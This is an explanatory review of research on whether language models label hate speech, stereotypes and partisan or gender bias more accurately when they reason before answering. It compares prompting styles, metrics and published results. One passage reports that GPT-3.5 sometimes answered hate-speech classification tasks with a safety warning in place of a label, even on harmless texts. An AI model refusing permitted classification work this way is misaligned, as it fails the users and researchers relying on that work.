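# Asking Language Models to Reason Before They Classify Bias

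## The task and the ways of asking

Bias classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses prejudice against a group of people or slants towards a political side. Platforms need these decisions to moderate posts, and researchers need them to measure how much hateful or partisan text circulates. The older method is to train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model, a program that continues text and can follow written instructions, can classify texts from an instruction alone. The user can request only the verdict or have the model write out some reasoning first. Experiments can test which works better, but interpreting the results requires knowing what the verdict is about, exactly what the model writes before it, and what the verdict is scored against.

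### What counts as bias in a text

A bias label marks a text as expressing prejudice or slant. Hate speech is the best-known case. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave survey participants a typical definition, in which hate speech expresses hatred towards a group or person because of a protected attribute such as race or religion, while offensive language is crude but targets no particular group. Stereotypes are often less overt. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) defines them as recurrent, socially constructed associations that ascribe fixed traits to people because of their group. Examples include "Older employees struggle with technology" and "Asian people are good at math". Neither contains an insult and the second is a compliment, so a search for hostile words would miss both. Sexism can appear as hate speech or as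 a stereotype. Partisan slant can lie in word choice, in framing, or in which facts an article leaves out, and it need not attack anyone.

Datasets define these categories differently. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 23 report no definition, 71 use a borrowed one and 41 use their own. Studies also differ on whether merely offensive text counts as hateful. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of hate speech moderation, uses a dataset labelled "hate", "offensive" and "normal", and merges the last two into "non-hate". *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a method for training hate speech detectors on machine-written reasoning, uses a different dataset and treats its "offensive" class as hateful. A rude post that attacks no group could therefore count as non-hate in the first study and hateful in the second.

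People and models also rate the same text differently depending on which definition of bias they are given. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans rated news articles for bias on a scale from 1 to 6, each using one of several definitions. Average ratings for "linguistic bias" were 3.77 when the definition concerned biased word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or assigns responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Four language models did the same task, and their ratings mostly shifted more than the human ones, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 4, although Llama 3.1 8B's ratings for gender bias barely changed. A fair comparison between ways of asking therefore has to use the same definition in every prompt, because otherwise an effect of the definition can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

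Whether a model is itself biased is a separate question, which researchers study by looking at the text it produces. For instance, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) has models continue about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, then scores the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. A model could do well on that test and still be bad at classifying bias in other people's sentences.

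### Four ways to ask about one sentence

The sentence "The new hire is 58, so I printed his emails out for him" contains no slur and names no group. Its target (the person or group it is about or against) is an older man and, through him, older workers. Its implied meaning (the claim it conveys without stating it) is that people of that age cannot cope with email. A prompt can ask for a verdict on the sentence in four ways.

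- *Direct labelling.* The prompt asks whether the sentence expresses a stereotype and permits only "yes" or "no". The model outputs one word.
- *Reasoning first.* The prompt asks the model to think step by step and then answer. The model might write that the sentence offers the man's age as the reason for printing, that nothing shows he wanted paper, and that the "so" only makes sense if people of 58 struggle with email. Then it writes "yes".
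- *Structured steps.* The prompt sets the questions: who is the target, what does the text imply about them, what did the author intend? The model answers "older workers", "they cannot use email" and "a mild joke or a clumsy favour", and then gives the label.
- *Label then explanation.* The prompt asks for "yes" or "no" followed by reasons. The reasons may match the ones above word for word, but the label is already on the page.

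Schemes differ in the questions they set. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset for reasoning about toxic language, separates what a message claims about its subject from the author's attitude to that claim, which may be belief, desire or intent.

Asking for a label then an explanation is easy to confuse with asking for reasoning first, because both produce a label and a rationale (the written reasons that accompany it). A loosely worded prompt, such as "is this offensive, and why?", can produce either order. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared direct answers with reasoned ones across 20 datasets. They tracked where the answer appeared in each output to make sure that the direct prompts produced it early.

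### The notation, and why reasoning can change the label

Write x for the text together with its instructions, y for the label and z for the reasoning. In the notation of Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, a comparison of reasoning strategies for text classification, direct labelling picks the label with the highest probability given the input:

ŷ = arg max p(y | x)

In reasoning first, the model samples a reasoning text z from p(z | x), then produces the label y from p(y | x, z). Structured steps work the same way, except that fixed questions constrain z. In label then explanation, the model produces y from p(y | x) and writes the rationale afterwards, so the rationale cannot change the label.

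The model writes z using only x and what it has already learned, so z contains no outside information, but it can still change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under direct labelling the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 for the sentence about the new hire, so the label is "no". When it reasons first, it has a 70% chance of writing a z that mentions the link between age and printing, after which "yes" has probability 0.9. The other 30% of the time it writes that the man probably prefers paper, after which "yes" has probability 0.1. The overall chance of "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the usual answer becomes "yes", but about a third of runs still give "no". Some methods therefore sample several reasoning texts and take a majority vote over the labels. The model also invented the man's preference for paper, but once this is in z, the model conditions the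 label on it as if it were a fact.

Averaging p(y | x, z) over every possible z need not give p(y | x), as it would if all these probabilities came from a single joint distribution. They come from different prompts, one for an immediate answer and one for reasoning first. The model also computes a new distribution at each point in the text, and nothing makes the label probabilities right after the prompt consistent with those after the reasoning.

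The technique comes from work on arithmetic and logic problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked solutions into the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked solutions with the phrase "Let's think step by step". The phrase raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% but brought no gain on commonsense questions. Yang and colleagues applied the technique to hate speech because recognizing veiled hostility also seemed to require intermediate steps.

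One example comes from Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts with human notes on their targets and implied meanings. It is a joke in which the writer says their "dark" humour "picks cotton". To see the implied meaning, a reader must connect "dark" with Black people and cotton with slavery. A model may have both facts stored but fail to combine them when it gives a one-word answer. If it writes them down first, they become part of the input it uses to choose a label.

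Wei and colleagues tested whether reasoning helped because of its content or only because it allowed extra computation. Using two large models and a set of school maths problems, they replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, and in another variant moved the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no reasoning. So on those problems, the reasoning had to contain real steps and come before the answer. It's much less obvious that a bias label depends as heavily on the reasoning before it, because the answer to a sum needs intermediate results, while a model may be able to judge a joke on first reading.

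### Prompted reasoning and reasoning models

Reasoning first, as described so far, needs only an ordinary model and a different prompt. A reasoning model is one whose developers have used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make it write long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, documents the procedure for a first version called R1-Zero. For each question the model produces 16 outputs. Simple rules give each output a reward r for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning inside the designated markers. The training then compares each output with its group:

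A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. No reward depends on the content of the reasoning. During training, the outputs grew longer, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released R1 went through further training stages, which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness on general questions.

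The rule-based rewards covered mathematics, code and logic, where a program can check the answer. Bias labels are often subjective, so competent and careful people can disagree about them, and no program can check who is right. Only experiments can show whether reasoning habits that help with equations also help with classifying bias.

Testing one model with its reasoning turned on and off isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model, since two models usually differ in many other ways. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models that have a thinking and a non-thinking mode in the same set of weights. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that training has taught the model to respond directly after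 this block. Users can also set a reasoning budget, so that when the reasoning reaches a chosen length, the software cuts it off and the model answers from what it has. Comparing the two modes is still imperfect because the developers trained them on different data, which may partly explain a gap between them.

The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing from the leading commercial models. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists classification among the common uses for the effort setting "none", yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do not accept that setting. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, users can turn thinking off in Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the top effort levels, but cannot turn it off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. These Claude models adjust how much they think and may skip thinking on a simple request. A prompt that demands "yes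 or no only" therefore no longer guarantees direct labelling, because the model may have produced a long, hidden z before answering. Researchers cannot read that z, because Anthropic returns at most a summary of it and OpenAI's interface does not return the raw text.

### Where the "right" labels come from

Researchers check a model's answers against an answer key, which for bias is a record of human opinions. Typically, several annotators read each text, and the dataset keeps the label that most of them chose. If two of three annotators see a stereotype in the sentence about the new hire, the correct answer is recorded as "stereotype", and a model that agrees with the third annotator is marked wrong.

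Wessel and colleagues measured how well annotators agree about bias by having several participants rate the same article under the same definition. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.39 overall, with 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 for gender bias.

Low agreement among annotators limits what a model's accuracy can show. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call a certain kind of text stereotyped. The majority of a random panel of three will then call it stereotyped with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. A model that always gave the answer most people would give could match only about 65% of such panels. On texts like these, a gain of a few points may mean that the model agrees more often with the people who happened to label the dataset. Wang and colleagues criticise merging annotators' labels for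 similar reasons and urge dataset builders to preserve the differing views.

### Scoring the labels

Suppose a model labels 100 texts, of which the answer key calls 20 stereotyped and 80 harmless.

| | Model flags the text | Model passes the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key: stereotyped | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Key: harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the model and the key agree, here 85 of 100, or 85%. It can make a poor model look good, since a model that never flagged anything would score 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually stereotyped, 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of stereotyped texts that the model flagged, 15 of 20, or 0.75. The false positive rate, which matters most to people whose harmless posts are removed, is the share of harmless texts that the model flagged, 10 of 80, or 12.5%.

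F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

This F1 treats "stereotyped" as the class of interest and leaves out the 70 harmless texts that the model correctly passed. The same formula gives 0.90 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.78, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The model that never flags anything has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

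Yang and colleagues report F1 for the hateful class alone, while Guo and colleagues report macro-F1. In the table above, the two scores differ by eleven points for identical behaviour.

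## Free reasoning before the label: effects on accuracy

Head-to-head comparisons give only limited evidence that reasoning first makes bias labels more accurate, though many researchers expect it to. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), for example, goes well beyond this evidence when it states that a written reasoning step "significantly improves performance on nuanced datasets" over direct classification. In the most informative comparison, small open models gained three or four points on partisan news when they worked through a set list of questions. On hate speech, an older commercial model did worse when it reasoned. Several other comparisons do not test this, because the model wrote no reasoning before its label even under the prompts they call "chain of thought".

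### How a comparison can mislead

A clean test would give a model the same instructions, definitions and examples twice, once asking for the label alone and once asking for reasoning and then the label. Published comparisons differ from this test in several ways, each of which can create or hide an effect of a few points.

The direct condition may itself contain reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing when the prompt asked only for the answer. Even when told to show no working, 29 open models answered at length a third of the time. The measured gain therefore depends on how strictly researchers prevent reasoning in the direct condition. The most accurate of 36 models gained 2.7 points from reasoning when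 compared with asking it for a direct answer, but 16.0 points when compared with forcing it to give one. Forcing direct answers also changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models. The tasks included arithmetic, so the gap may not be as large for bias labels. However, two of the studies below, one on hate speech and one on partisan news, also mention models giving explanations that nobody had asked for.

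Reasoning prompts often also include a definition, a list of warning signs or worked examples, any of which can raise the score even if the model does no reasoning. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), adding a definition of hate speech to a plain prompt for Llama-2-7B changed almost nothing, but adding definitions of both hate speech and non-hate speech raised F1 by 7% on average.

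Outputs that software can't parse are another source of error. The software usually looks for the label in a fixed place, and a model that writes several paragraphs has more chances to put it somewhere else. If the researchers count these outputs as wrong, formatting errors look like errors of judgement. If they exclude these outputs, the comparison covers only the models that follow formats well.

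Small differences in accuracy can also arise by chance. An accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about six points on a test set of 200 texts, and just over one point on 5,000. Running both prompts on the same texts usually reduces the uncertainty about their difference, but a gain of two points on a few hundred texts is still weak evidence. Even on a large test set, if each condition uses only one prompt, an effect of wording can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

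Finally, the models in the prompt comparisons below are old, the newest dating from early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are hard to add because users can no longer turn off their reasoning.

### Hate speech

Reasoning lowered accuracy most clearly in GPT-3.5. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) tested the model in autumn 2023 on HateCheck, a set of examples constructed to probe particular weaknesses of hate speech detectors. Some of the harmless examples use a possible slur in an innocent sense, such as "They are building a new dyke near the beach". The direct prompt asked for a yes or no answer, without explanation, on whether the text was hateful. A second prompt added context, and a third asked for chain-of-thought reasoning. Accuracy fell with these additions, although the team had expected each one to help.

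| Prompt | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98% | 73% | 89% |
| Context | 85% | 82% | 84% |
| Chain of thought | 81% | 79% | 80% |

The chain-of-thought prompt lost accuracy only on the hateful texts. It did slightly better than the direct prompt on harmless ones, so which of the two is more accurate overall depends on the share of hateful texts. The published scores imply that about 69% of the test texts are hateful, far more than on an ordinary platform. If each prompt kept its accuracy on each kind of text and only 5% of posts were hateful, the direct prompt would be right 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.73 = 74% of the time, the chain-of-thought prompt 79% and the context prompt 82%. Chain of thought would overtake direct labelling once hateful posts made up less than about 26% of the total. It would still trail the context prompt, which did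 better on both kinds of text and needed less computation.

The scoring rule also makes the nine-point gap harder to interpret. When GPT-3.5's safety training led it to reply with a warning about hateful language, the team counted the reply as "hateful". Such replies were therefore scored as correct on hateful texts, whatever the model would have decided, and as wrong on harmless texts that quote hate speech to oppose it. If they were more common under one prompt than another, part of the gap reflects those replies rather than how well the model classified. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that a complex prompt may obscure the task, or that models lose track of information in the middle of long inputs. The second explanation is doubtful because the prompts were built around a single short text. The experiment shows that asking for reasoning can lower accuracy, but it is poor evidence about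 models in use today because it tested only one wording per condition and one model from 2023.

A broader comparison of prompts found none that was consistently best. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, tested four open models on hate speech in Spanish, Portuguese, German, French, Italian, Turkish, Hindi and Arabic. They used social media posts and, in every language except Turkish, versions of HateCheck. They tried at least eleven prompt styles, including a plain question, a definition of hate speech, a moderator role, translation into English before classifying, and step-by-step reasoning. Each score is the average of three runs.

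Their main results give only the best prompt for each model, language and type of test, so we can't compare reasoning directly with the plain question, but we can count how often each wins. Among the 59 best prompts without labelled examples, chain of thought appears 7 times, once combined with a moderator role, and the plain question appears 8 times. If all eleven styles were equally good, each would win about five times. One of the chain-of-thought wins is weak evidence, since it came from BloomZ, the weakest model, which reached a macro-F1 of only 38 on German posts, worse than guessing. When the prompts included labelled examples, chain of thought was part of the best prompt in 7 of 30 cases, compared with 9 for definitions. Six of those seven wins came from the 16 cases involving social media posts. That hints at a benefit on messier text, although choosing the best prompt on the test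 data favours prompts that did well by chance.

In this study, labelled examples could help far more than any reasoning prompt. On German posts, Llama 3.1 8B went from a macro-F1 of 50 with its best prompt without examples to 78 with five examples and a note on cultural context, and Qwen2.5 7B improved by almost as much. Smaller classifiers trained on each dataset did even better on most of the social media sets, including Spanish posts, where the best trained classifier scored 83 and the best prompt 69. But on HateCheck, prompting scored 86 and the trained classifier 68, probably because the classifiers had learned patterns specific to one dataset and HateCheck tests cases outside it.

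Two favourable claims about reasoning and hate speech are hard to use. Ghorbanpour and colleagues' review of earlier work credits a 2023 study by Guo and co-workers (a different paper from *TextReasoningBench*) with finding that chain-of-thought prompts and labelled examples help. The review gives no scores or prompts, so it doesn't establish how large the gain was or whether the reasoning caused it. The optimistic view in the survey quoted at the start of this section is based partly on HateCOT, a dataset of more than 52,000 abusive texts with written explanations. Training on those explanations helped models cope with new kinds of abuse, but a model without such training may gain nothing from a request to reason.

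### Partisan and hyperpartisan news

The most useful comparison for bias labels comes from *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, presented at a 2026 conference on web and social media. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues compared ways of prompting three small open models on ten datasets in five languages. They concluded that a codebook generally worked best and often beat chain-of-thought reasoning. A codebook is a manual, like those social scientists give to human annotators, that defines each category and lists its signs, often with examples.

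Only four of the ten datasets concern slant. Two classify articles or headlines as hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) or not, and two classify news texts as left, centre or right. The other six cover fake news and harmful tweets about COVID-19. On the four slant datasets, the reasoning prompt mostly performed better, as these F1 scores show.

| Task and number of test texts | Model | Plain question | Question with definition | Codebook | Guided reasoning |
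|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan articles, 628 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.678 | 0.738 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
| | Mistral Nemo | 0.686 | 0.740 | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.780 | 0.789 | 0.810 | 0.711 |
| Hyperpartisan headlines, 201 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| | Mistral Nemo | 0.607 | 0.574 | 0.706 | 0.732 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.636 | 0.714 |
| Left, centre or right (CheckThat!), 5,198 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.437 | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.465 |
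| | Mistral Nemo | 0.422 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.464 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.404 | 0.395 | 0.377 | 0.422 |
| Left, centre or right (Qbias), 4,351 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.426 | 0.419 | 0.324 | 0.416 |
| | Mistral Nemo | 0.360 | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.401 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.311 | 0.355 |

Guided reasoning beat the codebook in 11 of the 12 rows and the plain question in 10. On average it scored 4.6 points above the codebook and 3.7 above the plain question. In 8 rows it beat all three direct prompts.

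For hyperpartisan news, the reasoning followed structured steps rather than being free. The prompt instructed the model to consider loaded language, manipulative rhetoric, selective framing, ideological bias, one-sided coverage and the purpose of the article before giving a label. The codebook for the same task covers nearly the same points (emotional words, exaggeration, framing, balance of views, intent) but requires only the label. Comparing the two therefore comes close to separating the effect of writing reasons from the effect of advice about what to look for. Guided reasoning scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but the average gain was less than two points because Qwen lost ten points on the articles. With 201 headlines in one set and 628 articles in the other, that average is too small to support a firm conclusion.

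The left, centre or right sets are large enough that sampling error is a minor worry, but prompt wording is a bigger one. The codebook prompt printed for this task contains no detailed rules and repeats the definition prompt's definitions of left, centre and right almost word for word, in a slightly different layout. Yet it scored lower in all six rows, by 4.4 points on average. If rearranging the same content can lower scores that much, the guided reasoning prompt's three-point average advantage over the definition prompt could also come from layout. The guided reasoning prompt also introduced new ideas, such as asking how a left-wing and then a right-wing reader would see the article. Still, it beat the definition prompt in five of the six rows, across three unrelated models, and that consistency counts in its favour.

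The harmful-tweet task accounts for most of the unfavourable summary. On that task, the codebook beat guided reasoning in all nine pairings of model and language, by 24 points on average. Maggini and colleagues attribute the poor results of reasoning mainly to languages that are rare in the models' training data. That explanation fits the scores poorly, because the average drop was larger for English tweets (31 points) than for Arabic ones (10 points). A mismatch between the prompt and the task seems a more likely cause. The reasoning prompt was an instruction to analyse the tweet "for fake news", with steps that included checking for bot-like patterns and judging whether the information was comprehensive. The codebook described harmful COVID-19 tweets in detail. A short personal remark about masks is rarely comprehensive, even when it is harmless. With the reasoning prompt, Mistral Nemo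 agreed with the answer key on 27.5% of the English tweets, whereas labelling every tweet harmless would have agreed on 84%.

Formatting problems may have added to the losses. Maggini and colleagues counted irregular outputs as wrong, though they say there were few. Early in the project, a stricter output template had cut the number of unreadable labels by about 99%. They also saw models give unrequested explanations under the direct prompts, and suspect that this left little for reasoning prompts to add. Ariel and colleagues measured this same unrequested reasoning. If the explanations came before the labels, the table would understate the gains from reasoning.

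Training on labelled articles improves the accuracy of partisan labels more than the choice among these prompts does. Llama 3.1 8B with guided reasoning scored 0.465 and 0.416 on the two sets labelled left, centre or right, where guessing would score about a third. With six labelled examples and no reasoning, it scored 0.476 and 0.441. After training on the thousands of labelled articles in each set, it scored 0.802 and 0.781. The gap was much narrower for hyperpartisan articles, where the model scored 0.820 with training and 0.792 with guided reasoning. This may be because one-sidedness shows in an article's language, while recognising a left or right leaning depends more on knowledge of politics.

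*Navigating Nuance* (Sar and Roy, 2024) reports a gain in classifying political bias that, because of how the prompt ends, is not evidence about reasoning. The study used Llama 3 70B to classify 17,704 statements, half of them politically biased and half unbiased. Macro-F1 was 0.688 with a plain question, 0.675 with eight labelled examples and 0.706 with a prompt the paper calls chain of thought. The statements were scored in 18 batches, and the chain-of-thought prompt beat the plain question in 15, tied in two and lost in one, so its gain of almost two points is unlikely to be chance.

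However, that prompt ends by telling the model to give only the label, without its steps of thinking. Sar and Roy wrote the reasoning into the prompt themselves, as two worked examples followed by criteria for short or incomplete texts. The model occasionally added a brief explanation anyway, but the method is direct labelling with better instructions. Those instructions also draw on the test data, because Sar and Roy took both worked examples from statements that the model had misclassified in the eighth batch and then kept that batch in the evaluation. One of their criteria says that a phrase such as "Fox News reports" may signal bias because of the outlet's perceived leaning. This rule may suit their dataset but fail on others, since a neutral sentence can name a partisan outlet. The result is still evidence of a small gain from criteria and examples, but a comparison of reasoning with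 direct labelling has to exclude such gains.

### Gender bias in documents

A similar doubt applies to the best-known numbers for gender bias. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) had models classify documents from search results as biased towards men, biased towards women, or neutral. They used Grep-BiasIR, an existing collection of 708 documents built around gender stereotypes, and labelled 893 search passages with the help of crowdworkers. They gave GPT-4o four versions of the same instructions.

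| Prompt for GPT-4o | Accuracy, Grep-BiasIR | Accuracy, search passages |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 89.0% | 77.5% |
| One labelled example | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Three labelled examples | 84.3% | 75.6% |
| Class with reasoning | 90.5% | 80.3% |

The reasoning version scores highest in both columns. It beats the bare instructions by about 11 documents in the first collection and 25 in the second, but it beats the version with a single example of a neutral document by only about one and four documents, respectively. Even at face value, asking for reasoning improved the results about as much as adding one example did.

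It is also doubtful that GPT-4o reasoned before it chose a class. The reasoning version replaced the last line of the instructions with a required format that puts the class first, after the marker "Class:", and the reasoning second, after "Reasoning:". If the model followed this order, it gave the label before the explanation, so the gain must come from the changed wording or from the model choosing differently when it is told to justify its choice. Swapping the two markers would be enough for a fair test.

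The study reports no reasoning scores for the open models. Mousavian and colleagues omitted those runs because the models often put the class inside the reasoning or left it out. This is more careful than counting the runs as errors, but it leaves only one model as evidence. On the search passages, that model scored below Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 81.5% with one example and no reasoning. A program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 71% there, because 636 of the 893 passages are neutral, so even the better prompts beat that baseline by only about ten points at most.

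### Judging replies to hate speech

Few of these studies use statistical tests to compare prompts. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) do so in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, which covers the related task of judging replies that challenge hateful messages. They compared the judgments of 12 open models with expert ratings of 1,400 message-reply pairs. The models rated each reply for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability, and in a separate task chose the better of two replies. Alali and colleagues then paired the results by model and quality to test whether the prompting strategies differed.

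For single ratings, the three prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). Average agreement with the experts, where 0 means chance, was 0.022 with definitions only, 0.018 with added examples and 0.013 with the chain-of-thought prompt. When the models chose between two replies to the same message, the averages were 0.073, 0.054 and 0.079, respectively. Adding examples significantly reduced agreement in this task, but the chain-of-thought prompt did not differ significantly from the prompt with definitions only (p = 0.582).

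The software in this experiment restricted each output to a valid score or choice, so no model wrote any reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt broke each quality down into a series of questions for the model to consider, and the model then answered at once. The experiment therefore tested whether listing questions helps when the model doesn't write down its answers to them. It found no sign that it does, but this doesn't show that written reasoning makes no difference. In the hyperpartisan results, models wrote out an answer to each question and mostly did a little better than with a codebook. The contrast fits the idea that the writing itself matters, though the tasks and models differ too much for the comparison to settle it.

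The low agreement makes even this finding weak. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models gave every reply the lowest score in 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and quality. A model that always gives the same score has an agreement of exactly zero, so changing the prompt can affect agreement only if it makes the model vary its scores. Under the chain-of-thought prompt, even more models gave every reply the same score, including every large model on three of the four qualities. Alali and colleagues also mention an earlier study of the same expert ratings, in which chain-of-thought evaluation brought GPT-4 closer to the experts on all four qualities but helped open models less consistently. Model strength could explain the contrast, as could the fact that only one of the studies included written reasoning.

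### Graders of political bias in model answers

AI companies now use language models to check other models' answers for political slant, so they have a practical choice between having the grader score directly and having it reason first. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents an automated evaluation based on a written definition of political bias. Anthropic's evaluation grades pairs of responses for even-handedness, and its documentation is more specific about how the grader produces a score.

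According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the evaluators score responses using the probability that the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigns to each possible grade as its next token, instead of the grade it writes. This resembles direct labelling, but has the advantage of producing a graded score to which they can apply a threshold. As a check, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Token probabilities were not available for GPT-5, so the evaluators used the grade it wrote and could not match the two graders' confidence thresholds exactly.

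The check changes the model along with the scoring method. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and may have reasoned at length before giving its verdict, while the Claude grader was trained by a different company on different data. The two graders' scores differed most on answers from Llama 4. Anthropic's staff found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response was neutral and helpful in tone but failed to engage with the request. This difference concerns what even-handedness requires, and a clearer definition might remove it whether or not the grader reasons first. To isolate the effect of reasoning, one grader would have to score the same pairs under the same definition, once with reasoning and once without, and people would have to judge the pairs on which its verdicts differ.

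## Asking for target, intent and implied meaning first

The reasoning prompt that did well on partisan news listed points for the model to consider before it chose a label. Research on hate speech and stereotypes uses similar structured steps. Published gains from these steps range from about one point to fifteen, and the largest comes from a study with a weak baseline. Several well-known results don't show whether a model benefits from working through the steps itself before labeling, because human annotators supplied the correct answers or because the model learned from written reasons but gave the label first when tested. Whether the steps help a model that has to work out the answers itself depends mainly on how often it gets them right.

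### The questions in Social Bias Frames

Many later schemes build on the questions for human annotators in *Social Bias Frames* (2019), where Sap, Gabriel and colleagues defined seven things to record about a post. Three crowdworkers answered the questions for each of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. The table gives the possible answers and how often pairs of workers agreed. The last column gives answers for an example from the paper, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The implied statement comes from the paper, and the other answers are plausible ones added here.

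| Variable | Possible answers | Agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | yes, maybe, no | 76% | maybe |
| Intent to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | 75% | probably not |
| Lewdness | yes, maybe, no | 94% | no |
| Group or individual | group, individual only | 74% | group |
| Targeted group | free text | 80% | women |
| Implied statement | free text | – | women are less qualified |
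| In-group language | yes, maybe, no | 94% | maybe |

Offensiveness covers rudeness, disrespect and toxicity. The workers judged whether a post could offend anyone, a broader test than whether it offended them personally. Intent is a separate variable because people can offend without meaning to. A joke by someone who could not pronounce Korean artists' names, for example, is labelled offensive but not intended to offend. Lewdness marks sexual content, which may offend people without expressing any prejudice.

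Workers next decided whether a post insulted only an individual or drew on relations between social groups. Swearing at someone is an individual insult, but adding a homophobic slur brings in a group. If a post concerned a group, the workers named it and wrote two to four stereotypes as short sentences, such as "women are less qualified". Finally, they judged whether the post's author might belong to the group, because a slur can be hostile from an outsider but friendly from a member. A short post rarely gives enough information to tell. Workers agreed 94% of the time on this question, mostly because they seldom answered "yes". Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.17, compared with 0.46 to 0.62 for the other multiple-choice questions.

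Anyone who turns this scheme into a prompt has to change its order. The workers judged offensiveness first and answered the group questions only if they thought the post might be offensive. Sap and colleagues also trained two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, to produce the answers in that order. The models therefore generated the main label before the target and implied statement, so neither could affect the label. Structured steps put the questions about target and implied meaning first and apply them to every post, including harmless ones.

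The target of the example sentence is women. The implied meaning is that the additional women would be less qualified, since only then does it make sense to link hiring more women with lowering standards. The intent is probably not to offend, as the author may see the remark as a defence of merit. These answers naturally lead to the label "stereotype". But if the model instead writes that the sentence merely defends high standards for all candidates, its steps contain no sign of prejudice, and it will probably answer "no stereotype", even if it would have answered "stereotype" when asked directly.

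On the test posts, Sap and colleagues' GPT-2 model reached an F1 of 79 for offensiveness and 70 for whether a post concerned a group, but their models were poor at writing out the implied statements. Current models are far more capable, but they may still recognise prejudice and misstate what the prejudice is.

### Adding the speaker and the situation

The implied meaning of a sentence can also depend on who says it to whom. If a woman who chairs a hiring committee said "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" to a colleague who had proposed an easier test for female applicants, she would mean that women don't need an easier test.

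Social Bias Frames captures such differences only through the question about in-group language. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, added three pieces of context: the situation, the speaker and the listener. Given these, the model describes seven things in its own words:

- the speaker's intent
- the target
- the difference in power between the speaker and the target or listener
- the implied meaning
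- the emotional reaction of the target or listener, such as anger
- the cognitive reaction, meaning the lessons they might draw or what they might do later, such as avoiding a particular teacher
- the type of offence, in one to three words

To test how much context matters, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of contexts intended to make the same statement offensive in one and harmless in the other. They tested models only on cases where all three annotators agreed about the offensiveness. Accuracy in detecting offensiveness dropped by 29% when a model was not given the context. Some loss was inevitable because a model given only the statement cannot tell the two situations apart.

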